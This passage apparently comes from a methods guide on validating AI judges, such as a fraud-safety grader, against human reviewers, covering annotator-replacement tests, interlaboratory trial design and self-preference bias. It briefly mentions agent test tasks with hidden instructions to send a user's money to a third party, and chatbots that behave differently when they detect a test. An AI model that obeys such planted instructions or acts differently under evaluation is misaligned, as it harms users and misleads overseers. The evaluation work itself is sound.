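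For the test in step 3, let d be 1 for a reply on which the reviewer scores higher, −1 for one on which the grader does, and 0 for a tie. With n replies and a standard deviation of s, the statistic is

t = (mean of d − ε) / (s / √n)

A strongly negative t counts as a win for the grader. The correction sorts the p-values of the m tests from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

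For three reviewers, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The grader wins every test up to the last one that meets its threshold.

With three reviewers and yes-or-no labels, only two kinds of reply affect the result. A reviewer beats the grader when all three reviewers agree and the grader disagrees with them. The grader beats a reviewer when it agrees with the other two against that reviewer. Every other case is a tie, including when the grader agrees with a lone reviewer against the majority.

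Suppose the panel and the grader label 100 new replies, many of them borderline. The grader contradicts a unanimous panel on 12. It sides with the majority against A on 12 replies, against B on 8 and against C on 2. With ε = 0.15, the results are:

| Reviewer left out | Reviewer scores higher | Grader scores higher | ρʰ | ρᶠ | t | p | Grader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −3.05 | 0.0015 | Yes |
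| B | 12 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.88 | −2.46 | 0.008 | Yes |
| C | 12 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | −1.38 | 0.085 | No |

The winning rate is 2/3, so the grader passes, although it never did better than any of the reviewers and contradicted the whole panel on 12% of the replies. It would beat none of the three reviewers with ε = 0.10 and all three with ε = 0.20.

The result therefore depends heavily on ε. As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They accept any value the researcher can justify, including by how serious mistakes would be. But the suggested ε is largest for tasks that need experts, where mistakes often do the most harm. A company that uses the test for a safety grader should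 probably choose a smaller ε or, as the paper suggests for high-stakes uses, require a higher winning rate.

### Results in 2025 and later uses

Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. Eight datasets had at least one passing model, and adding four worked examples to the prompt raised that number to nine.

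Results also varied within datasets. In the skin lesion dataset, every model that could process images passed on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on questions about shape. The fraud company should therefore test each criterion separately.

These models are now well behind the best ones. Without worked examples, none of them passed on SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, even with ε = 0.2. Omar and colleagues ran the same test in 2026 with ε = 0.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the best of several prompts, beat all three SummEval annotators.

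Other researchers have since used the test to justify their own judges. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, a judge that combined several models beat all three experts on 50 answers with ε = 0. However, the experts agreed only moderately with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. The test compared each expert and the judge with the average of the other two experts. A judge that avoids extreme scores may do well in that comparison even if its legal judgment is no better than the experts'.

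*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, found at least one combination of model and prompt that passed the test for 90 of its 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of all 5,787 attempts passed. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some could pass by luck, because the test corrects for the number of annotators but not for the number of judges tried. A researcher who picks the best of many judges should test it again on new items.

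In *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students served as annotators and could discard any question they felt unable to evaluate. The test's result doesn't cover the discarded questions, but a safety grader also has to label replies that reviewers would rather skip.

### AltRA-Test: swapping one rating at a time

The Alternative Annotator Test needs many labels from each annotator. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators who rated ten pairs each, far too few to test each person separately. The study instead reported the average of ρᶠ across annotators, which is useful for comparing judges but has no pass mark.

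The AltRA-Test by Omar and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't need to know who gave which rating. It draws a random sample of the items, with replacement, and picks three human ratings for each. It then makes a copy of this panel in which the judge's rating replaces one human rating per item. If R_h is Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and R_m is alpha for the mixed panel, the test calculates

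R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

and repeats the whole procedure several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions. This is a non-inferiority test whose margin lets disagreement rise by at most 10%.

The fraud grader from the worked case would fail this test, even though the same labels pass another published test. Suppose the grader also sided with a lone reviewer on three replies, so that the reviewers were split on 25 of the 100. Two reviewers then disagree on an average of 16.7% of replies, and the grader disagrees with a reviewer on 21.3%. In a mixed panel, two of the three pairs include the grader, so average disagreement is 19.8%. If the grader and the reviewers each flag 40% of replies, alpha falls from 0.65 to 0.59. The loss is about 0.065, and the test allows only 0.035.

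Omar and colleagues compared the tests in simulations, where they knew the correct labels and could make the judge either more accurate or less accurate than the humans. With 200 items, the AltRA-Test accepted 98% of the better judges and about 1% of the worse ones. At any given rate of wrongly accepted judges, it accepted more of the better judges than the older tests did. When the humans shared a bias that the judge lacked, it accepted only 2% of the worse judges, compared with 18% for the Alternative Annotator Test.

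The researchers then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47%, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the prompts on the same data. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on the severity of hate speech or the intensity of loneliness in a text. On the loneliness task, the humans' alpha was 0.90, and swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it to 0.57.

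One image dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test's decisions. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

The paper's finding that about 100 items often suffice comes partly from judges that had already passed with 300 items. The researchers looked for the smallest sample with which each judge would have passed, and the median was 111. In simulations with four possible labels, the test accepted 88% of the better judges with 100 items. With two labels, it accepted only 82% of them even with 200 items, so a company with a yes-or-no safety grader should plan for more than 100.

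The choice of test made a large difference on DICES-350, a dataset of conversations rated for safety. Of 11 judges, nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test with ε = 0.1 and four passed the AltRA-Test. Only two passed the Statistical Turing Test, the equivalence test He and colleagues used to check whether GPT-4o mini could replace one person in a group. When the researchers applied the AltRA-Test separately to 13 demographic groups of annotators, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three judges that passed the test overall failed it narrowly among Latinx annotators.

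### The two-step rule in Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* tested 54 models on a more factual task, which was to compare an AI system's answer with a known correct answer. Three people rated each of 1,994 answers. In the first step, a judge's scores had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the average human score, and 36 models passed. The second step is the kappa comparison described earlier, expressed as a z-score:

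z = (judge's kappa − human average) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Twenty-three models had z-scores between −1 and 1 and qualified as human-like. Another four scored above 1. The paper calls these "super-consistent" and places them in the same top tier, so in practice the z-score test excludes only models that score below −1.

The width of this band depends on how much the kappas of the human pairs differ, and with only three pairs it can vary a lot. If the three kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the band runs from 0.792 to 0.808, and a judge with a kappa of 0.74 fails. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the average is the same but the band runs from 0.72 to 0.88, and the same judge passes, even though neither the judge nor the decision it supports has changed. Rating more answers would make each kappa more precise, but three pairs would still give a very rough estimate of how much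 people in general differ.

The published results also don't fit the formula. Apart from the judge's kappa, the formula uses only the human pairs, which are the same for every judge, so a higher kappa should always give a higher z-score. But Qwen2.5-32B passes with a kappa of 0.753 and Mixtral 8x7B fails with 0.754. The paper mentions a human average that changes with the judge in the group, which might explain this, but the formula doesn't include such an average. The paper's text also gives 0.781 as the lowest kappa among the passing judges, well above Qwen2.5-32B's. Anyone using the rule would first need to decide how to calculate the human average.

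### Replacing one reviewer or the whole panel

These tests compare a judge with one annotator, but a company that adopts a judge usually replaces the whole panel. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of harmful replies, independently of the others. The majority label is wrong only if at least two of them miss the same reply:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

A grader that is as good as one reviewer misses 20%, almost twice as many as the panel. It could pass a replacement test and still exceed the company's 15% limit on misses.

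Bias causes a similar problem. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three trained annotators checked an AI judge on ten answers to business cases. The judge's score was within ten percentage points of a human's in 40% of comparisons, and two humans' scores were that close in 46.7%. The paper describes these rates as similar. But the judge was 6.4 points more lenient on average. One annotator that lenient would raise a three-person panel's average score by about two points, while a judge grading alone would raise the average by the full 6.4. These figures are rough because they come from only ten answers, but closer agreement would not have removed the problem.

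The AltRA-Test's margin also grows with the reviewers' disagreement. If the grader and reviewers flag equally often, the 10% allowance lets the grader disagree with a reviewer up to 15% more often than two reviewers disagree with each other. The limit is 11.5% of replies if reviewers disagree on 10%, and 34.5% if they disagree on 30%. Passing shows that the grader disagrees with this panel's reviewers not much more often than they disagree with each other, but not that its error rate is low enough for the company's decision.

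### How a bad judge can pass

Very poor annotators can make a random judge look acceptable. Suppose three annotators label 100 replies by flipping coins, and the judge does the same. The annotators are unanimous on about 25 replies, and the judge loses ground by contradicting them on about half of those. Each annotator is outvoted by the other two on about 25 replies, and the judge gains ground on that annotator by siding with the majority on about half of those. The losses and gains roughly cancel out. With ε = 0.15, t is about −3 for each annotator, so the judge will usually pass.

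Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could misuse the test by choosing weak annotators. They recommend reporting the annotators' agreement and, when it is low, using a smaller ε and more items. Reporting agreement would reveal annotators who label at random, but adding items would make the grader more likely to pass, because it is no worse than those annotators. The AltRA-Test has the same weakness. When human agreement was below 0.05, a random judge passed in 62% to 92% of simulated runs.

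Good annotators don't guarantee a good result either, because averaging can hide rare but serious errors. Suppose the panel's three reviewers read 200 replies, six of which contain a complete scam message for emptying someone's bank account. The reviewers agree on all 200, and the grader never flags anything. Each reviewer scores higher than the grader on the six scam replies and ties with it on the other 194. The mean of d is only 0.03, so even with ε = 0.10, t is −5.8, and the grader beats all three reviewers despite missing all six scams.

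Something similar can happen with real data. In SummEval, 89% of the majority scores for a summary's consistency with its source were 5 out of 5. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass on this criterion. The small Mistral model did pass, and it was the only one of the six models with scores similarly skewed towards 5.

The AltRA-Test would reject the grader that never flags anything, because when reviewers agree perfectly, the test allows no loss of agreement. But for yes-or-no labels, it counts every disagreement equally. If the sample also contained many minor cases, a grader could make up for missing the six worst scams by agreeing with reviewers slightly more often on the rest.

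### Adjustments for imbalance, experts and annotator quality

Calderon and colleagues handle imbalanced labels by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. In the bank scam example, each harmful reply gets a weight of 200/6, or about 33, and each harmless one a weight of about 1. The mean of d rises from 0.03 to 0.50, and the grader fails. The weighted sample is only as informative as about 23 equally weighted replies, because the six harmful replies carry half the total weight. The company should therefore also collect more harmful replies. Weighting also treats a complete scam the same as a minor case with the same label. The company would need a scoring rule that gives the worst cases extra weight, which the test allows.

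If only one expert is available, the test can treat the expert's labels as correct and check whether the judge matches them more closely than ordinary annotators do, less the usual allowance. The fraud company could have one investigator label 100 replies, then compare how well the grader and its regular reviewers match those labels, though weak reviewers would again make the grader look good.

When annotators differ in skill, the researcher can give each a quality score, for example from a qualification test, and use the scores to weight the annotators' labels, the winning rate or both. If the company in the worked case counts C, its most experienced reviewer, three times in the winning rate, the grader's wins over A and B count for two of five points, and the grader fails with ω = 0.4. The company has to set these weights in advance, as it does the margin.

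### Which test suits which claim

The fraud grader's written claim limits how many harmful replies it misses, so a replacement test can support that claim but can't establish it. Other claims need other tests:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The grader can take one seat on a panel whose members all label the same replies | AltRA-Test, or the Alternative Annotator Test with a small ε |
| The grader can take one seat when different people label different replies | AltRA-Test, if the reviewers' alpha is at least 0.2 |
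| The grader suits each group of reviewers | AltRA-Test within each group |
| The grader varies as much as a person does | An equivalence test of agreement, usually with more than 300 replies |
| The grader matches an expert at least as well as ordinary reviewers do | Alternative Annotator Test with a single expert |
| The grader is more accurate than people, and the correct answers are known | Alternative Annotator Test with ε = 0 |
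| A few of many candidate models deserve a full study | Correlation and kappa, as a first screening |
| The grader's flag rate is within 5 points of the panel's | Two one-sided tests with a fixed margin |
| The grader misses at most 15% of the replies the panel flags | One-sided test of the miss rate, with a separate limit on false alarms |

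## Repeating the trial across teams, models and sites

So far the company has tested only with its own engineers, copy of the fraud grader and panel. Another team following the same instructions might build a slightly different grader, and other reviewers might interpret the definition of usable help differently. Laboratories look for such differences by sending identical samples to several sites and comparing the results.

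### The laboratory trial

NMKL's protocol for methods that count microorganisms requires at least eight valid data sets from eight participants. The participants must come from more than one country and at least four organisations, not counting the organiser, and no organisation may supply more than three data sets. People who helped prepare the samples may not test them.

The organiser adds the target at low, middle and high levels to a food that still contains its natural bacteria, and includes a negative control. Each participant tests two portions from each level with both methods on a fixed date. The portions are coded so that participants don't know the level. Eight participants, three levels, two methods and two portions give 96 results, not counting the controls.

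The duplicate portions make it possible to separate two kinds of variation. Repeatability is the spread of results when one laboratory tests the same material again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the spread when different laboratories test it, so it also includes the differences between laboratories. For p laboratories that each report duplicates A and B:

s_r = √(sum of (A − B)² / 2p)

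s_L² = variance of the laboratories' averages − s_r² / 2

s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

Here s_r is the repeatability, s_L² the variance between laboratories and s_R the reproducibility. The second formula subtracts s_r²/2 because averages of two results would differ a little even if all the laboratories worked identically. If s_L² comes out negative, the protocol sets it to zero.

NMKL's low-level example has eight laboratories, with results as base-10 logarithms of the counts:

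| | Reference method | Alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | 2.27 | 2.20 |
| Sum of (A − B)² | 0.0569 | 0.2992 |
| Repeatability, s_r | 0.060 | 0.137 |
| Variance of the laboratories' averages | 0.0104 | 0.0044 |
| Variance between laboratories, s_L² | 0.009 | 0 (calculated as −0.005) |
| Reproducibility, s_R | 0.110 | 0.137 |

The protocol prints rounded totals that would give 0.006 for the reference method's variance between laboratories, but the original readings give 0.009.

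Future results of the alternative method should fall between 2.01 and 2.39 (2.20 ± 1.41 × 0.137), which is from 0.26 below the reference average to 0.13 above it. Both ends are well inside the limits of ±0.5, so the method passes at this level. It also passes at the other two.

The two methods have similar reproducibility, but their variance comes from different sources. About 70% of the reference method's variance comes from differences between laboratories, which no laboratory can remove by testing more portions. All the measured variation in the alternative method arises within laboratories, so averaging more portions would reduce it. Evaluators could apply the same calculation to a judge that returns severity scores, with two runs per reply in place of the duplicate portions.

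### Yes-or-no results and the number of sites

A single yes-or-no result carries less information than a count, so LaBudde and Harnly recommend at least 12 replicates per laboratory at each level. The *Salmonella* trial by Ge and colleagues used eight for most participants. At the low level, the culture method had a repeatability standard deviation (s_r) of 0.48 and a between-participant standard deviation of 0.14. For yes-or-no results, s_r is roughly √(POD × (1 − POD)), where POD is the probability of detection, so it is close to 0.5 for any method that detects about half of the samples. The between-participant figure is therefore the informative one, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.33.

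LaBudde and Harnly consider eight laboratories enough for a reasonable estimate and ten desirable. They advise enrolling at least 12, because some will drop out. With fewer than six, the conclusions apply only to the laboratories that took part.

This rule reflects the difference between random and fixed effects. A random-effects analysis treats the laboratories as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies, so it can predict results in a laboratory outside the trial. A fixed-effects analysis describes only the laboratories in the trial. If laboratories' true averages follow a bell curve, and we could measure each one exactly, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate with four laboratories, from 0.66 to 2.0 times with eight, and from 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten. Four laboratories therefore provide very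 little information about a fifth, and going from eight to ten narrows the interval only slightly.

The sites need to differ from one another as well as be numerous. Ten teams inside one company would meet the required number, but their results would reveal little about how people outside the company would use the grader.

### What counts as a laboratory for a judge

Researchers who repeat an AI judge's evaluation may change any of five things, and each change answers a different question.

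| What changes | Question answered | Counterpart in food testing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | Does the same grader repeat its verdicts? | Duplicate portions |
| The team that builds the grader from the written protocol | Can others follow the protocol? | Participating laboratory |
| The host or hardware | Does the computing set-up affect verdicts? | Instrument |
| The judge model | Does a different judge reach the same conclusion? | A different kit |
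| The human panel | Is the reference stable? | Analysts who perform the reference method |

Rerunning one configuration measures only repeatability, which can be perfect in a judge that often disagrees with people. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges compared the same 500 pairs of chatbot replies three times. GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict all three times on 81% of pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on every pair. But Gemini's kappa with human votes was only 0.30 across the full study of 4,000 pairs.

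To test how a change of host affects the judge alone, the organiser has to send every site the same saved chatbot replies, just as a laboratory trial uses portions from the same batch. Vij and colleagues report that in the joint government test of ten languages, Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests in slightly different computing environments. Japan's team generated new replies as well as new verdicts, so a difference in its scores could come from either.

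Panels in different places may apply different rules. Canada's team assessed the Cantonese replies under Canadian law. The copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired there, so a request designed to test copyright violations was no longer a violation. Panels for the fraud grader could likewise disagree about a message that asks for a deposit before a viewing, if that is normal in one country and a warning sign in another.

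The closest match to a participating laboratory is a separate team that builds the grader from the same written protocol. The team would write its own code, send the prompt through its own account and handle errors in its own way. Along the way, the prompt may lose a line break or a word may change.

### How much small changes to a prompt matter

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how small prompt changes affect seven judges. They ran the judges with an original prompt and three altered versions, which contained typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms.

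Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here each text has a hidden quality θ, and each version of the prompt plays the part of a question. The chance that version p gives a text a rating of at least k is

1 / (1 + exp(−α_p × (θ − β_pk)))

The value α_p describes how sharply that version separates good texts from bad ones, and β_pk is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of being rated k or higher.

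Choi and colleagues then applied two checks. First, the variance in quality among texts with the same rating should be similar for all four prompts, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of at most 0.10. Second, at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality should reflect real differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

No judge passed both checks on every criterion. On news summaries, 9 of the 28 judge-criterion pairs passed, and on images none of the 42 did. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning helped some judges. For GPT-4o, the coefficient of variation for how natural a dialogue sounded fell from 0.28 to 0.01. But adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instructions made GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five dialogue criteria. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be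 more consistent.

The first check can also miss an error that matters for a safety grader. If a typing error raised every rating by one point without pushing any past the top of the scale, texts that shared a rating would still share one, so the coefficient would not change. But a grader with a fixed threshold would withhold more replies. A trial across teams should therefore compare the labels themselves.

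LaBudde and Harnly would call this kind of experiment a robustness study, which deliberately varies a method's critical settings. It is useful to run one before the company recruits other teams, because it can show which parts of the protocol need exact wording.

### Why ten teams can share one error

Suppose ten teams build the fraud grader correctly, but the underlying model fails to recognise scams inside stories. All ten graders miss the same replies, so the variance between teams is zero. The grader looks highly reproducible, but its miss rate hasn't improved.

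Comparing the teams cannot reveal this error, just as agreement between judges cannot reveal an error they share. Adding teams helps little. If the errors of any two teams correlate at 0.9, the earlier correction for replies that share a request gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9), so the ten teams are equivalent to about 1.1 independent teams.

Food laboratories in a trial also use the same kit, so they share its weaknesses. Their trials can still expose a shared error because the organiser knows which samples are contaminated and the participants also run the reference method. A trial of a judge needs human labels for the same reason. Without them, it can show that teams can follow the protocol, but not that the judge's labels are right.

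### Repeating a comparison with another company's model

When developers have no human labels, they often repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested whether this works, after registering their hypotheses and planned analysis. They used 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous replies. The votes covered nine chatbots in 33 pairings. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each judge read every pair of replies in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its choice changed with the order.

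Agreement with individual votes was low, with a median kappa of 0.22. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot rankings would still be stable. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. They required a median above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached 0.89, which means that 2 of the 36 pairs were in a different order from the human ranking. Opus and Sonnet each had 6 such pairs, and Luna had 15.

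The human votes showed a statistically significant winner in 23 of the 33 pairings. The next table shows how often the three cheaper judges reached a significant conclusion about those 23, both alone and in agreement with another judge.

| Source of the conclusion | Conclusions reached | Matching the human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
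| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring agreement raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90% but left most pairings undecided. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not help because both made the same single mistake. A developer without human votes could not tell these two situations apart. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its poor results may reflect that setting more than the model.

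Collecting more verdicts from the same judge did not reliably fix the problem either. With up to 100 verdicts per pairing, Opus still failed to recover the human result consistently in 8 of the 23 pairings, and Sonnet failed in 6. Human votes gave a stable result in all 23 pairings with 100 or fewer votes each.

The three cheaper judges also disagreed with the voters on the same pairs of replies more often than chance would produce. When all three picked a winner, all three contradicted the vote 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of this overlap probably comes from odd votes, since each pair had only one voter, and three good judges would all disagree with an odd choice.

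Five judges are too few to support conclusions about judges in general under LaBudde and Harnly's rule. The population they would represent is also unclear, since a handful of companies make most of the widely used models. Two judges that use different models are different alternative methods, so agreement between them cannot replace validating either one.

### The joint government tests

The nearest existing equivalent to an interlaboratory trial of AI judges is a series of exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, which the United States, Britain and Singapore led. According to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and multilingual questions, and showed that participants needed to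 align their methods.

Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the AI judge's results in the second exercise looked fairly similar across the ten languages, but that people who knew the languages found errors in the results. Similar results at different sites can also hide errors.

Vij and colleagues give detailed figures for 800 Japanese replies, 400 from each of two chatbots. The judge and the annotators agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in 90% of cases for the first chatbot and 95% for the second. But the judge caught only 41 of the first chatbot's 81 unacceptable replies and 11 of the second's 30, so it missed just over half overall. It wrongly flagged none of the other 689 replies. The annotators could see the judge's verdict and the chatbot's name, which may have pulled their labels towards the judge's and made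 the miss rate look lower than it was.

The third exercise moved from conversations to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests for help with fraud or for private information. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as hidden instructions to send the user's money to a third party. Two AI judges and human annotators labelled each agent's conduct as a pass or a fail.

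The first judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the second on 23% to 41%. UK AISI reports average disagreement of about 23% and 28%. Both judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but they were stricter in Mandarin. In one task, the user told the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, the agent started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had already done part of the harm, but some judges passed it.

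The organisers had learned from the second exercise and kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet. But Seah and colleagues relied on a single run for each language and agent, and Singapore's team carried out the main tests. The other countries mostly translated the tasks and labelled the results in their own languages, so the language, the translation and the panel all changed together. A high disagreement rate in Telugu could come from any of the three. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's labels for the English tasks. Repeated labelling like this can separate the effect of the panel from that of the language, and the fraud grader's trial needs much more of it.

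### A trial for the fraud grader

A feasible version might look like this:

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Sites | 12 teams from at least eight organisations, each with its own engineers and three trained reviewers |
| Common replies | 48 at every site: 12 harmless lookalikes, 12 borderline replies, 12 with partial scams and 12 with complete scams |
| Separate replies | 60 per site, drawn at random from recent fraud-related tests, with no reply or request used twice |
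| Replicates | Each grader labels every reply twice, on different days; each reviewer labels it once |
| Blinding | Mixed order and coded names; reviewers do not see the grader's labels |

The common replies follow the laboratory design of three levels and a negative control. Because every site reads the same text, differences between the graders' labels must come from how the sites built or ran them, and differences between the panels' labels must come from the reviewers. However, having 12 sites read the same 48 replies still tests the grader on only 48 different replies. The separate replies, up to 720 in total, add variety.

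At two minutes per reply, each reviewer needs about three and a half hours, and the 36 together need about 130. AI judging costs little by comparison, as Han and Kim spent about $157 on all of theirs.

To analyse the separate replies, the company calculates the grader's miss rate at each site, using the first run and that site's panel, and treats each site as one observation. The upper 95% confidence bound for the average of k sites is

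average + t × standard deviation / √k

where t comes from a statistical table. The grader passes if it meets three conditions:

1. The upper bound for the miss rate is below 15%, the limit in the written claim.
2. The upper bound for the false alarm rate, calculated in the same way, is below 10%.
3. No site's grader differs from the majority of the sites' graders on more than 5 of the 48 common replies.

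The third condition is there because a good average can hide one site where the grader works badly. The second run of each grader measures repeatability and does not count towards the pass rule.

Suppose 11 teams finish and one never returns its data. At each site, the panel finds usable help in 18 of the 60 separate replies. At ten of the sites, the grader misses between zero and three of the 18, or 16 of 180 (8.9%) in total. The standard deviation across these sites is 5.4 percentage points, which is no more than chance would produce with 18 replies each. With t = 1.83, the upper bound is 12.0%, so these ten sites meet the first condition.

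At the eleventh site, the grader misses nine of the 18 because the team's software cut off every reply after 300 words. With this site included, the average miss rate is 12.6%, the standard deviation is 13.4 points and the upper bound is 20%. The result depends on whether the company may exclude the site.

### When to leave out a site

As with the equivalence margin, the company has to settle the grounds for removal before the trial. LaBudde and Harnly allow an organiser to remove a laboratory for cause, such as spoiled samples, contamination or a failure to follow the instructions. NMKL's protocol for counting methods uses no statistical tests for outliers, so an unusual result alone is not a reason for removal.

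In Ge and colleagues' trial, excluding two of the 14 participants cut the DNA test's false-positive rate from 12% to 1%. With everyone included, the test gave a positive result on 13 of 112 uncontaminated samples, and those two participants accounted for 12 of the 13. The researchers removed their data because culture had confirmed *Salmonella* in some of the samples, which left one false positive in 96 samples. Contamination in the laboratory is a plausible cause, much as in the sets of results dropped from certificate No. 055. But culture also found *Salmonella* in one uncontaminated sample from a third participant, whose data stayed in. A written exclusion rule would have made clear whether that participant belonged in the analysis.

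Researchers studying AI judges make similar choices about what to exclude. Han and Kim disclose that they registered six judges but dropped one for practical reasons after seeing the results for the three Claude models. They also report that leaving out Luna would have raised the median τ from 0.67 to 0.78, still below their threshold. Seah and colleagues left out tasks that the annotators had marked as impossible to assess. Some annotators used that label more readily than others, which affected the disagreement rates.

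For the fraud grader, valid reasons for exclusion could include using the wrong model version or letting reviewers see the grader's labels. Refusals, unreadable answers and time-outs should stay in, because users will encounter them too. Even a low refusal rate, such as Opus's 0.76% in Han and Kim's study, could matter, because a safety grader might refuse mainly when a reply contains a complete scam. Dropping those cases would remove some of the most important ones.

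Whether the eleventh site stays in the trial depends on the protocol. If the protocol included an instruction to submit the whole reply, the company can exclude the site for not following it, but should publish the results with and without that site. If the protocol did not mention length, the team followed it correctly and other users could easily make the same mistake, so the site stays in and the grader fails. The company can then add the missing instruction and repeat the trial on new replies.

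## When the judge and the graded system are not independent

In all the trials so far, the fraud grader had no influence on how the chatbot wrote its replies. Laboratory protocols assume the same independence without stating it. A test kit doesn't affect which bacteria are in a piece of chicken, so a miss rate measured on one set of samples should hold for similar samples later. But a chatbot and its judge may have learned from the same text, and the developer may have trained the chatbot on the judge's scores. The chatbot may also behave differently when it detects a test. Each of these can make a judge perform worse in use than its validation study suggests.

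### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate outputs from its own model, or from related models by the same developer, higher than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because the outputs a judge rates higher may actually be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated answer quality from judge bias by having every judge compare the same answers. Models from four families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. The answers from a judge's own family came from a sibling model, so no judge rated its own answers. The table shows the average share of comparisons that each family won, with a tie counting as half a win.

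| Family of the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

With the answers held fixed, the Qwen and Yi families each gain 7.6 points from a related judge. A simpler measure, which compares each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, gives the Qwen judge a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, so this measure exaggerates the Qwen judge's bias and hides the Yi judge's.

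Adjusting for human verdicts also left the family effect almost unchanged on the pairs where two annotators agreed. They agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so this adjustment may have missed some differences in quality. Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the effect.

Newer judges show a less regular pattern, so a developer can't infer a judge's bias from its provider. Han and Kim compared their five judges' verdicts with human votes for each provider's chatbots. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own provider's chatbots over others by 17, 13 and 19 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked its own provider's chatbots down by 14 points. GPT-6 Luna had no clear preference for OpenAI's chatbots, but scored Anthropic's almost 25 points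 higher than the voters did.

Some reported self-preference may also be a measurement error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) traces much of it to hard questions that the judge answers wrongly, and estimates that correcting for this could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. In *Preference Leakage*, Li et al. (2026) found that judges favour models trained on text from a model related to the judge, even if the developer's name gives no hint of the connection. In Mahbub and Feng's *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026), replacing a few words with synonyms to disguise who wrote an answer reduced self-preference, but the bias returned when the researchers removed the differences in style more thoroughly.

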